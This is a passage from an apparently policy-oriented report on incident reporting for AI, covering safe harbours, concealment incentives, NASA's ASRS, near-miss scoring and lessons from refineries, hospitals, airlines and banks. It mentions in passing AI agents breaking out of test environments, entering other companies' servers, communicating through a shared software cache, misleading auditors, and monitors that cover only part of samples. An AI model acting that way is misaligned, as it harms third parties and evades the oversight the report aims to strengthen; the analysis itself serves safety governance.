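Two people who each marked ten incidents at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These scorers agree well about the mild incidents but poorly about the severe ones, which are the reason for having a score.

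Agreement between two scorers doesn't prove that a score is right, since people with the same training may overlook the same route to a disaster. Disagreement is often more informative. If one scorer thinks a network rule would have stopped the agent and the other doesn't, someone can test the rule. If one has imagined a larger catastrophe, that scorer's written scenario should show where the extra loss came from. All of this depends on the scorers getting accurate facts from a company that may prefer a low score.

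## Getting companies and staff to report

A full report of an incident mostly benefits other developers, who can avoid repeating it, while the company that files it may face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of some customers. The success of an incident reporting system therefore depends heavily on how it treats people who report honestly.

### Learning and accountability

A reporting system meant for accountability needs names, a duty to report serious harm, and a recipient with the power to punish. One meant for learning usually works better when the recipient can't punish anyone and keeps names secret. In the nine industries Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to coordinate voluntary reports from companies and staff. A regulator may prefer not to ask for reports, because a long list of failures could make it look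 ineffective. Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need separate systems if it wants both accountability and learning.

In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records. Trout and colleagues describe a similar problem in cyber insurance, where insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence.

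A duty to report doesn't solve this if its wording is vague. When the US road safety regulator didn't make clear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or said the defects were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

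### NASA's reporting system

The best-known learning system is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created it in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, an investigation of a 1974 airline crash had revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing information. The FAA asked NASA to receive the reports because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

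The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA an account with their name on a detachable strip. NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot for more details. It then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything in the account that might identify anyone involved. If the report describes an urgent danger, NASA promptly passes it to the FAA without the names. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline.

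The FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. It can still act if it learns of the violation from another source, such as a radar record. In that case it may record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
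- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached. The system is therefore mainly for dangerous events that did not end in an accident, and investigators with legal powers deal with the rest.

Pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver, according to AOPA. The system is meant to work this way, but the incentive probably affects which events they report, since pilots who have broken no rule have less to gain.

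Other industries have had trouble copying ASRS. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers would be even harder to protect. Deleting a company's name from a report about a hacking test with a thousand agents would hardly disguise the company, because only a few could have run such a test, whereas thousands of pilots could have flown at the wrong altitude. A company that runs millions of agent sessions might also lose its waiver for five years after a single violation. ASRS seems a better model for reports from individual employees and users than for reports from developers.

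### A developer's choice

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent entered another company's server, and nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost the developer $4 million in legal expenses, lost business and a delayed release. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance somebody finds out. If somebody does, the developer would face the same $4 million in costs plus a $1 million penalty for not reporting.

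expected cost of silence = chance of discovery × (cost of exposure + penalty)

With a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of hiding an incident is 0.1 × ($4 million + $1 million), or $500,000. That is an eighth of the $4 million cost of reporting it. Reporting would become cheaper if the chance of discovery rose above 80% or the penalty rose above $36 million, with the other unchanged. California's highest fine is $1 million per violation.

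*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives essentially the same condition for software agents that might mislead an auditor. Checks don't have to catch every false report, as long as the chance of detection and the penalty are together high enough.

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet its conditions. Suppose a safe harbour waives fines and keeps the report out of court, which lowers the cost of reporting by $3 million. A company that doesn't report gets no protection.

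| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, $1 million penalty, 10% chance of discovery | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Safe harbour, with the same penalty and chance | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Safe harbour and a $10 million penalty | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Safe harbour and a 30% chance of discovery | $1 million | $1.5 million |

With these numbers, the safe harbour works only when combined with a larger penalty for silence or a higher chance of discovery. The example leaves out conscience and long-term reputation, which may explain some of the voluntary disclosures of 2026.

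### The reward for not looking

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Suppose the safe harbour and the $10 million penalty are both in force, and monitoring costs $300,000 per incident found.

| Choice | Expected cost per incident |
|---|---|
| Monitor and report | $1.3 million |
| Monitor and stay silent | $1.7 million |
| Don't monitor | $0.4 million |

A company that doesn't monitor has concealed nothing, so it pays no penalty for silence and faces only a 10% chance of the $4 million. Raising the penalty won't help, because only companies that monitor can incur it. Monitoring has other benefits, such as stopping an incident early, but a duty to report only known incidents gives companies a reason not to monitor.

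One solution is to apply the penalty to anything reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Not monitoring would then cost 0.1 × ($4 million + $10 million), or $1.4 million, and monitoring and reporting would be the cheapest choice again. The FAA's 10-day limit works similarly, since it can run from the date a pilot should have known about the violation.

For AI, a regulator would first have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. These gaps are known because the companies disclosed them. Punishing every missed incident would be a mistake because it would give companies a reason not to search their old records. Requiring a minimum level of coverage would be fairer and easier to check.

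### How tail weighting affects honesty

If an office ranks reports by potential harm, a company must also decide how dangerous to make an event look. Suppose the office investigates any event that scores above $500,000, and an investigation would cost the company $2 million by delaying its next release. The agent's breakout from its test environment scored $1 million under the higher estimate of its danger and $100,000 under the lower one, so only the higher estimate would lead to an investigation.

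Both estimates are defensible, so the company can choose the lower one without anyone being able to prove it lied. It would have less freedom to understate harm that had already happened, because customers who lost $500,000 could prove it with bank statements. Some reporters can also gain from a high score, so an employee who wants management to act, or a competitor, might exaggerate what could have happened.

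*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) presents a model of bank reporting that helps explain why low scores are hard to correct. Banks estimate the probability that transactions are suspicious, and a scoring rule rewards them for accuracy once the truth is known. The rule is designed so that a bank earns the most, on average, by giving its honest estimate. Honesty is then a stable outcome if the reward exceeds the extra costs of being honest. One assumption, however, is that a bank's own report doesn't affect the chance that the truth becomes known.

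A tail-weighted queue violates that assumption. Investigators don't examine reports with low scores, so nobody discovers when a score was too low. Even an investigation can't establish the true chance that a near miss would have escalated, because it happened only once and didn't escalate. Replays and a careful review of the remaining barriers can only refine an estimate of that chance.

### Keeping scores honest

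The simplest remedy is for the office that receives the report to do the scoring. The developer would state which systems the agent could reach, what credentials it held and which safeguards worked, and the office would estimate the potential harm. The developer could still leave out a credential, but misreporting a fact is easier to punish than giving an optimistic probability. The office would need people who understand the system well enough to notice what is missing.

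It should also audit a random sample of the reports that received low scores. Suppose a false report that lowers the score saves a company $2 million, the office audits half of such reports, and auditors spot half of the false ones. The chance of getting caught is 25%. To make honesty at least as cheap, the penalty F must satisfy

0.25 × ($2 million + F) ≥ $2 million

so it must be at least $6 million. If the office audited only one report in ten, the penalty would have to be $38 million. Auditing half is realistic for an office that receives a few dozen serious reports a year, but not for one that receives thousands. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests using independent auditors to detect misreporting, with legal sanctions for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately.

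Penalties should depend on whether a company concealed an incident, not on how much harm the incident could have caused. If the fine rises with the severity score, a company has another reason to keep the score low. Even without that link, companies have reasons not to report honestly, since an investigation takes up staff time and may delay a release. The office can let unaffected work continue, but a release that is too dangerous to go ahead has to be delayed, and the company will always have a reason to avoid that delay.

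Employees can also reveal an incident that the company has hidden, or dispute its account of how close the incident came to disaster. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, note that the Californian and EU rules include protections for whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends going further by accepting anonymous tips and paying whistleblowers a share of any resulting financial sanction. US financial regulators pay 10% to 30%. Money played some part in 27% of the cases studied, although rewards were rarely available.

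A share of a small fine may not be enough to persuade employees to report. California's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is modest for somebody who might never work at an AI company again. Employees would get no reward if a safe harbour waived the fine, but that may be acceptable, because rewards would then go mainly to those who exposed what their company had hidden.

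People who report anonymously can still fear being identified, according to Wei and Heim, and their reports are harder to follow up. NASA's returnable strip, which carries the reporter's name, is a reasonable compromise because an analyst can call the reporter before returning it.

Outsiders also need a way to report incidents, probably through the company. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with product problems reported them to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. An office that waits for the public to write to it would miss most of these complaints, but it could require companies to pass on any that describe an event on its list.

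### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for the EU and US states:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which company an agent belongs to.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
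6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

In the payoff example, identifying agents better makes discovery more likely, and a safe harbour reduces the losses from reporting. Some of the other recommendations are harder to put into practice.

#### Safe harbours

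A company may still keep quiet for fear of lawsuits if a safe harbour waives only a regulator's fines. But a safe harbour that also blocks every claim by victims denies compensation to people who never agreed to it. ASRS takes a middle course by protecting the report while letting the authorities use other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, a business whose server was breached could still use its own logs to sue the company that reported the incident.

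*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours with stricter conditions. The company must find the violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, and some serious or bad-faith cases don't qualify. The audit condition is particularly useful because it rewards companies for looking for violations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop of a proposed framework for frontier AI, with no blanket safe harbour.

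These ideas are compatible if the protection covers near misses but not severe harm that has already occurred, which is roughly the limit ASRS uses. A company whose agent had just caused a disaster would gain nothing by reporting it, but a disaster is much harder to hide than a near miss. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible, since nobody knows how AI developers would respond.

#### Independent investigation

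After the Hugging Face breach, METR investigated by agreement with OpenAI and left several important questions outside its scope. The law could set the scope of a required investigation, but the investigator would also need the power to obtain records and, ideally, to run the model.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, is an obvious model. According to Wei and Heim, companies have a reason to cooperate with it because it has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and affected parties take part, which gives the companies access to what it learns. A developer's engineers would be almost indispensable in an AI investigation because they know the system best, but they shouldn't control the conclusions.

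If companies decide whether a near miss is "sufficiently serious", they can avoid an investigation by scoring it low. The investigating body should therefore be able to open a case itself, including in response to a tip from an employee.

#### Data preservation

A company that fears lawsuits has a motive to delete logs early, and it can usually defend this as good privacy practice. A rule that specifies which records to keep, and for how long, removes much of that choice. It also gives the company less reason to avoid looking for incidents, because an investigator can search the records later.

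The duty to keep records has to apply before anything goes wrong, because an order to preserve evidence can't recover a log that has already been deleted. It could also require companies to keep a copy of an agent's records on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

#### Follow-up

A developer's plan to prevent a recurrence can be too specific to the last failure, or can include better training but no way to check whether it worked. A regulator could ask in advance for a test, such as repeating the incident under several variations and reporting how often the agent still escapes.

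Follow-up also affects whether people keep reporting. The railway companies that left their scheme thought it achieved little, and AI staff would presumably lose interest too if they never heard what happened to their reports. ASRS publishes its findings, so pilots can see that someone used their reports. An AI office could tell each reporter what changed as a result, or why nothing did.

### The Stanford and CSET proposals

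GovAI wants companies to be required to report near misses. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and other Stanford researchers, proposes a narrower start. Companies would have to report a short list of severe events, and reports of less severe ones would be voluntary. The government would review the list regularly and extend it as the system matured. A safe harbour would protect companies that report promptly and openly, but would not cover wilful negligence or misconduct. Those who report could also receive benefits such as pooled industry data or technical help.

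Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would similarly make reporting mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses.

The Stanford approach would be easier to run, but companies would have the least obligation to report the events that matter most for rare disasters. It would differ less from GovAI's approach if the short list included severe security failures whether or not anyone was hurt. Gailmard and colleagues mention security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior" as possible triggers.

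In their CSET report *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) add a third route, reports from the public and journalists. They want a common minimum standard so that different agencies collect comparable data, and an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. They also suggest fitting AI systems with recorders like those on aircraft. When something goes wrong, these could save a snapshot of the system's surroundings and technical state. The recorders would preserve data largely automatically, though companies would worry about trade secrets and security.

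Stanford would rely more on existing institutions. A failure in an AI medical device would go to the drug and device regulator, and one in aviation to ASRS. This avoids duplicate reports, but a break-in by an AI agent into another company's servers wouldn't clearly fall under either. CSET's proposed investigation agency would suit such cases better, and CSET's common standard would make it easier to connect related failures in a hospital and a bank.

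### Voluntary sharing among laboratories

Leading developers already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. They can share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and may use what they receive only for safety and security.

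The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025) said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear. Such sharing can quickly spread a technical fix between companies that trust each other, but it does much less for a hospital that uses one of their models, or for a government that wants to know how often agents escape.

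The Forum, which represents the companies that would have to report, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports do. It says broad duties could produce so many reports that important ones are missed, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The second concern is valid, but exempting anything a company has shared from mandatory reporting would create a large loophole. A better rule would leave the duty unchanged and bar regulators from using the shared message itself as evidence.

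A newer proposal called SAFE was still open for comment in August 2026, according to the newsletter TinyFish (2026). It would have a company notify an affected organisation immediately, send a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. Immediate notice would have spared Services Australia a wait of at least 29 days. But reports would go to the alliance itself instead of an independent body, and TinyFish notes that SAFE has no legal safe harbour.

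### Cost, secrecy and carelessness

Cost is a reasonable objection. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government can build a reporting system in stages, without a large new agency or enormous spending. That is plausible for collecting reports but less so for independent investigations. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and one thorough investigation can occupy specialists for months.

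How burdensome reporting is for companies depends partly on how well governments coordinate. Wei and Heim cite 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, from 22 US agencies. They also describe a better arrangement, in which the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and forwards each to the right agency. An AI company could send one short notice to a similar office and explain the causes later. The extra time would also address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that early deadlines produce unreliable analysis.

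Security-sensitive details are harder to handle. Cybersecurity researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw and publish it once it is fixed. AI developers may have no complete fix to wait for, because models fail probabilistically and training may only make a failure rarer. An office could give the full account to a few investigators and send other developers a shorter warning without the exact method, for example that agents had used a shared software cache to communicate. Some developers would learn less than they wanted, but that seems better than giving every reader a working attack.

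The last objection is that safe harbours give legal immunity to careless companies. Existing programmes partly answer this by limiting who and what they protect. The FAA excludes deliberate violations, crimes and people with a recent violation from protection. A separate airline programme lets employers discipline staff unless the employee's own report is the only source of information, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

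These limits don't exclude ordinary carelessness, because a careless violation is usually inadvertent. A safe harbour that excludes only wilful misconduct would protect some companies that should have known better. The protection could depend on a repair that passes a test, and a company could lose the protection if it had the same kind of failure again.

Even so, immunity may not reduce what careless companies pay. In the payoff example, a company with no safe harbour and a $1 million penalty would stay silent, at an expected cost of $500,000 per incident. With a safe harbour and a $10 million penalty for silence, it would report and pay $1 million, twice as much as before, and other developers would learn what went wrong.

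## Whether tail weighting changes what organisations do

A company can report an incident honestly, and an office can score it sensibly, without anyone acting differently afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a direct test in AI of whether ranking incidents by potential harm changes what organisations record, investigate first or fix, though there are a few exercises on paper. The stronger evidence comes from refineries, hospitals, spaceflight, airlines and banks, and only partly applies to AI.

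### The nearest tests in AI

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten incidents. The researchers found no earlier work that had tried such criteria on real cases. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The criterion for near misses covered an incident in which an agent platform exposed its database. The harm rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale but could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the flaw. Yet the same criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper also lists as a near miss.

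The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and no organisation had to act on the results. The exercise shows which incidents such a rule selects, but not whether anyone would treat those incidents differently.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared monthly counts with severity-weighted totals for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from the AI Incident Database. The severity weights were 1, 3, 10 and 50. From 2014 to 2025, the monthly count was flat while the weighted total rose slightly, though the rise may be due to chance (p = 0.078). The correlation between the two series was only 0.47, so an office watching the count would often worry about different months from one watching the weighted total.

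The weights came from a rating of each incident's impact on national security, and no incident received the top weight. The lower ratings are doubtful for the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Both happened in the first half of the period, and there were so few severe events that a weight of 50 for each would have weakened the upward trend and might have reversed it.

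### Refineries after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. CSB (2025), a digest by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes how a drum overfilled and liquid shot out of its stack. The board found that BP had focused mostly on the rate of personal injuries, while its management of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, had serious deficiencies. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) adds that 23 people had died at the site in the previous 30 years.

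Most injuries are falls, cuts and strains, so a site can have a low injury rate while its pressure valves are failing. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig's well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people, visiting managers were aboard partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury. The board's chairman said that several of its investigations had found companies making the mistake of judging major-accident risk by injury rates, according to EHS Today's *Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

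CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) treated process safety metrics as a key issue. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published a standard set of them in April 2010. Keim, who described the set to the board for API, lists four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from the process, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open, and Tier 4 covers how well a site follows its own procedures.

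Companies adopted the new count quickly. Refineries with 92% of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to their trade association, according to Keim. API publishes rates for a somewhat smaller group. The rates below are events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year.

| Year | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.1232 | 0.2861 |
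| 2012 | 0.0749 | 0.2226 |
| 2013 | 0.0711 | 0.2240 |
| 2014 | 0.0782 | 0.2114 |
| 2025 | 0.0574 | 0.1356 |

The Tier 1 rate fell by 53% from 2011 to 2025, but by only 23% from 2012. API prefers five-year averages, which fell by 33% and then levelled off. The drop in the first year is too large to be chance, but refineries rarely become that much safer in a year, so companies were probably still learning the definitions. API also changed the definitions in 2016 by revising the thresholds for both tiers, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The refiners' association, AFPM, warns against reading much into year-to-year changes in rare events.

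There is good evidence that a new standard changed what companies record, and moderate evidence that it made leaks rarer. There was no comparison group, and refiners had many other reasons to spend money on safety after the Texas City explosion.

It is harder still to say whether disasters became less likely. In 2015, an explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, threw a roughly 40-ton piece of debris to within a few feet of a tank of hydrofluoric acid. A release of the acid could have poisoned people far beyond the site. The third edition of API's standard made severity weighting compulsory, according to CSB. But the weights depend on the injuries, the damage and the amount released, so they would not reflect how narrowly the debris missed the tank. Tier 3, which API intends for use inside companies, comes closer to recording near misses.

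AI developers could copy the part that worked. A leak is easy to define because a measurable amount of material is somewhere it shouldn't be. An AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system is almost as easy to define, and a developer can count such entries whether or not they harm anyone.

### Heinrich's triangle

Counting small events helps to prevent large ones only if the two have something in common. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that they do. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the less serious accidents at its base would also reduce the number of major injuries at the top.

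Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his numbers. Later figures often contradict the managers' conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and critic of the triangle, cites US insurance data from 1999 to 2003 in which injury claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent, but claims over $50,000 became only 7% less frequent. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, studied Finnish industry from 1977 to 1991. In construction, fatal accidents were more frequent when recorded accidents were less frequent (a correlation of −0.82). A likely explanation is that companies recorded fewer of their small accidents, which would also make the base of the triangle a poor guide.

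People who defend the triangle usually make a narrower claim, that small and large accidents share causes even if their ratio isn't fixed. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of British railway events of different severity and found them mostly similar. Linda Bellamy (2015) analysed about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands. The ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied greatly between hazards, but within one hazard, such as falls from a roof, the less severe accidents provided useful information about the fatal ones.

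Bellamy's distinction resolves much of the dispute. Someone studying an overfilled drum can learn a lot from earlier overfillings but little from slips on a wet floor. Similarly, thousands of wrong refunds are weak evidence about whether an AI agent will break into other companies' servers, but a dozen break-in attempts that a permission check refused are probably strong evidence. An office that wants to learn about rare disasters should therefore collect small events that could have led to the same kind of disaster, rather than small events in general. This works only for known kinds of disaster, because somebody has to know how a disaster happens to choose which events to collect.

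### Near misses that look like successes

In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying shuttles while engineers investigated the foam loss. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

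Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this reaction in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged the manager of a space mission, who made the same decisions whether the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that rovers had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same probability of damage. The earlier escapes seem to have made that probability feel less dangerous.

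Some relaxation after a near miss can be rational. If an engineer's knowledge is equivalent to having observed ten storms, one of which destroyed a rover, another storm without damage lowers the estimated risk only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11. But the participants in the experiment already knew the risk, so they had no reason to change their estimate.

The later work is more encouraging for tail weighting. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) varied how they described near misses in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Scoring an event's potential harm is one way to present it as a disaster that almost happened.

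These were mostly individuals making hypothetical choices, with no budget to defend and no product to release. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues, provides some evidence from a real organisation. It combined records of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions with two further experiments, and found that people recognised near misses more readily when the organisation was emphasising safety. That supports changing how an event is described, but a severity score is a weaker signal than an organisation's priorities. If a manager's bonus depends on the release date, a high severity score may have little effect.

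### Too many hospital reports

Hospitals have far more experience collecting incident reports than AI developers do, and have often collected more than they could use. Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues (2015) analysed about 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals. About 70% described no harm, and 0.9%, or more than 50,000, described severe harm or death. Hospitals that reported more did not have lower death rates.

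In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae argues that health services copied aviation's collection of reports but not the investigation that makes them useful. Patient-safety experts interviewed by Imogen Mitchell and colleagues (2016) complained that reports were poorly processed and led to too little visible action. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of how many investigations were missing, but they are consistent with the fact that one analyst can't read thousands of reports a month.

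England's national system prioritised reports by the harm that had occurred, with clinicians individually reviewing those of severe harm and death. This is sensible when staff are scarce, but a dose ten times too large that a nurse noticed in time would normally be grouped with the large majority of reports, which involved no harm.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, tried something closer to tail weighting. From around 2000, its staff scored each event for both its actual and its potential severity, and combined each score with how likely they judged the event to recur. A high potential score required a full investigation even if nobody had been harmed. James Bagian and colleagues (2001), who ran the programme, found that reports rose 30-fold and reports of high-priority close calls rose 900-fold.

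This may be the best evidence from any field that giving weight to potential harm changes what people record. A 900-fold rise implies that the department had recorded almost no near misses before. The programme also brought in training, new software and protection for people who reported, so the effect of the scoring alone is unknown. The rise in reports doesn't mean that fewer patients came to harm. AI developers presumably also start from a low number of recorded near misses, so they should expect many more reports when they first ask for them. The department's rule limited the number of full investigations, and England's reviewers would have had even more to read without a rule of their own.

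### What organisations change after a failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the history of orbital rocket launches to study how an organisation's chance of failure depended on earlier successes and failures, both its own and those of other organisations. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the benefit lasted longer. Larger failures led to more improvement than small ones.

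Launches are useful to study because everyone can see how they ended, but for the same reason the study offers little support for ranking near misses. It suggests that organisations change after realised disasters, which is the habit that tail weighting is supposed to improve on. Part of the result may also arise because launch companies retire a design after a rocket explodes, or because an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one.

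Airlines are a closer comparison. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley followed US airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with itself over time. Accident rates improved after an airline's own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The researchers found no improvement after near misses without clear signs of danger.

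An office could try to apply this by attaching a description of the worst likely outcome to each harmless-looking report. The study doesn't prove that this would work. Obvious dangers, such as an engine fire, may be easier to fix than a confusing instruction in a manual, and an official's description might alarm people less than seeing smoke. Still, this study bears more directly than the others here on whether near misses lead to action.

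Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, also found that airlines learned more from accidents and incidents with varied causes than from repeated ones with the same cause, perhaps because a repeated cause invites a quick, familiar explanation. If a tail-weighted queue always puts the same type of alarming event at the top, organisations might therefore learn less from it than the severity scores suggest.

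There is hardly any baseline data on how often organisations act after AI incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 48 of the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, about 5%, had a report tagged as an official response. Many companies may have fixed a problem without announcing it, and an official response can be just a blog post, with no change in practice.

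### The banks' extreme-loss models

In 2004, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, agreed rules that let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against fraud, lawsuits and system failures. The models had to estimate the annual loss that a bank would expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years. The committee withdrew this option in 2017 because it had concluded that the models were too complex and that their results weren't comparable between banks.

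A small example makes the difficulty clear. Suppose a bank has had 100 losses above €1 million in ten years, and they follow a Pareto law with an estimated exponent *a* of 1.2. At ten such losses a year, the single loss *x*, in millions, that the bank should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years satisfies

10 × x^(−a) = 1/1,000

so x = 10,000^(1/a), or about €2.2 billion. The 95% interval for *a* runs from about 0.97 to 1.43, which puts the loss anywhere between about €0.6 billion and €14 billion. Two honest banks with the same history could choose very different figures, and both would prefer the lower one.

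The replacement starts from a bank's size and income, and multiplies the resulting figure B by a factor that depends on past losses:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

L is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. If L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If the losses then double, the multiplier rises to about 1.24, which raises the capital requirement by about 24%. The committee moved from estimated extreme losses back to realised ones, and deliberately limited their effect. Some jurisdictions, including the EU and the UK, went further and fixed the multiplier at 1.

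This is strong evidence against tying a fine or a capital requirement to an estimated tail, but weaker evidence against using such an estimate to choose which report to read first. A bank has to hold an exact amount of money, while an office with ten reports only needs a rough order and can correct a bad choice the following week. Even so, an error of a factor of 20 will scramble any ranking of events whose scores are close together.

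### False alarms and neglected harms

Most near misses that look alarming would have come to nothing. If an office sends urgent warnings about all of them, people stop reading. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the warnings that hospital software gives doctors about drug doses and interactions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Some of those overrides were correct, but a doctor who is usually right to dismiss a warning will probably dismiss the important one too.

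Vivid scenarios can also distract people from larger risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this shift caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, several times the number of people who died aboard the four aircraft. An AI office could make a similar mistake if it assigned its best people to imagined attacks on power stations while a faulty benefits system was cutting off thousands of families.

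Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that discussion of AI safety already pays too much attention to dramatic failures. They think many of the most consequential failures look like ordinary work. For example, a summary may sound better supported than it is, and employees may not check it because they have found the system reliable for months. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Its argument is only partly an objection to tail weighting, because the growing trust it describes is one way a rare, severe error gets through.

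Harms spread over many people are a more serious difficulty, because tail weighting ranks individual reports. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point scale, so no single report would reach the top of the queue. Grouping incidents with the same cause helped in this case, but in others there is no incident to group. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure doesn't establish how many of them the chatbot harmed.

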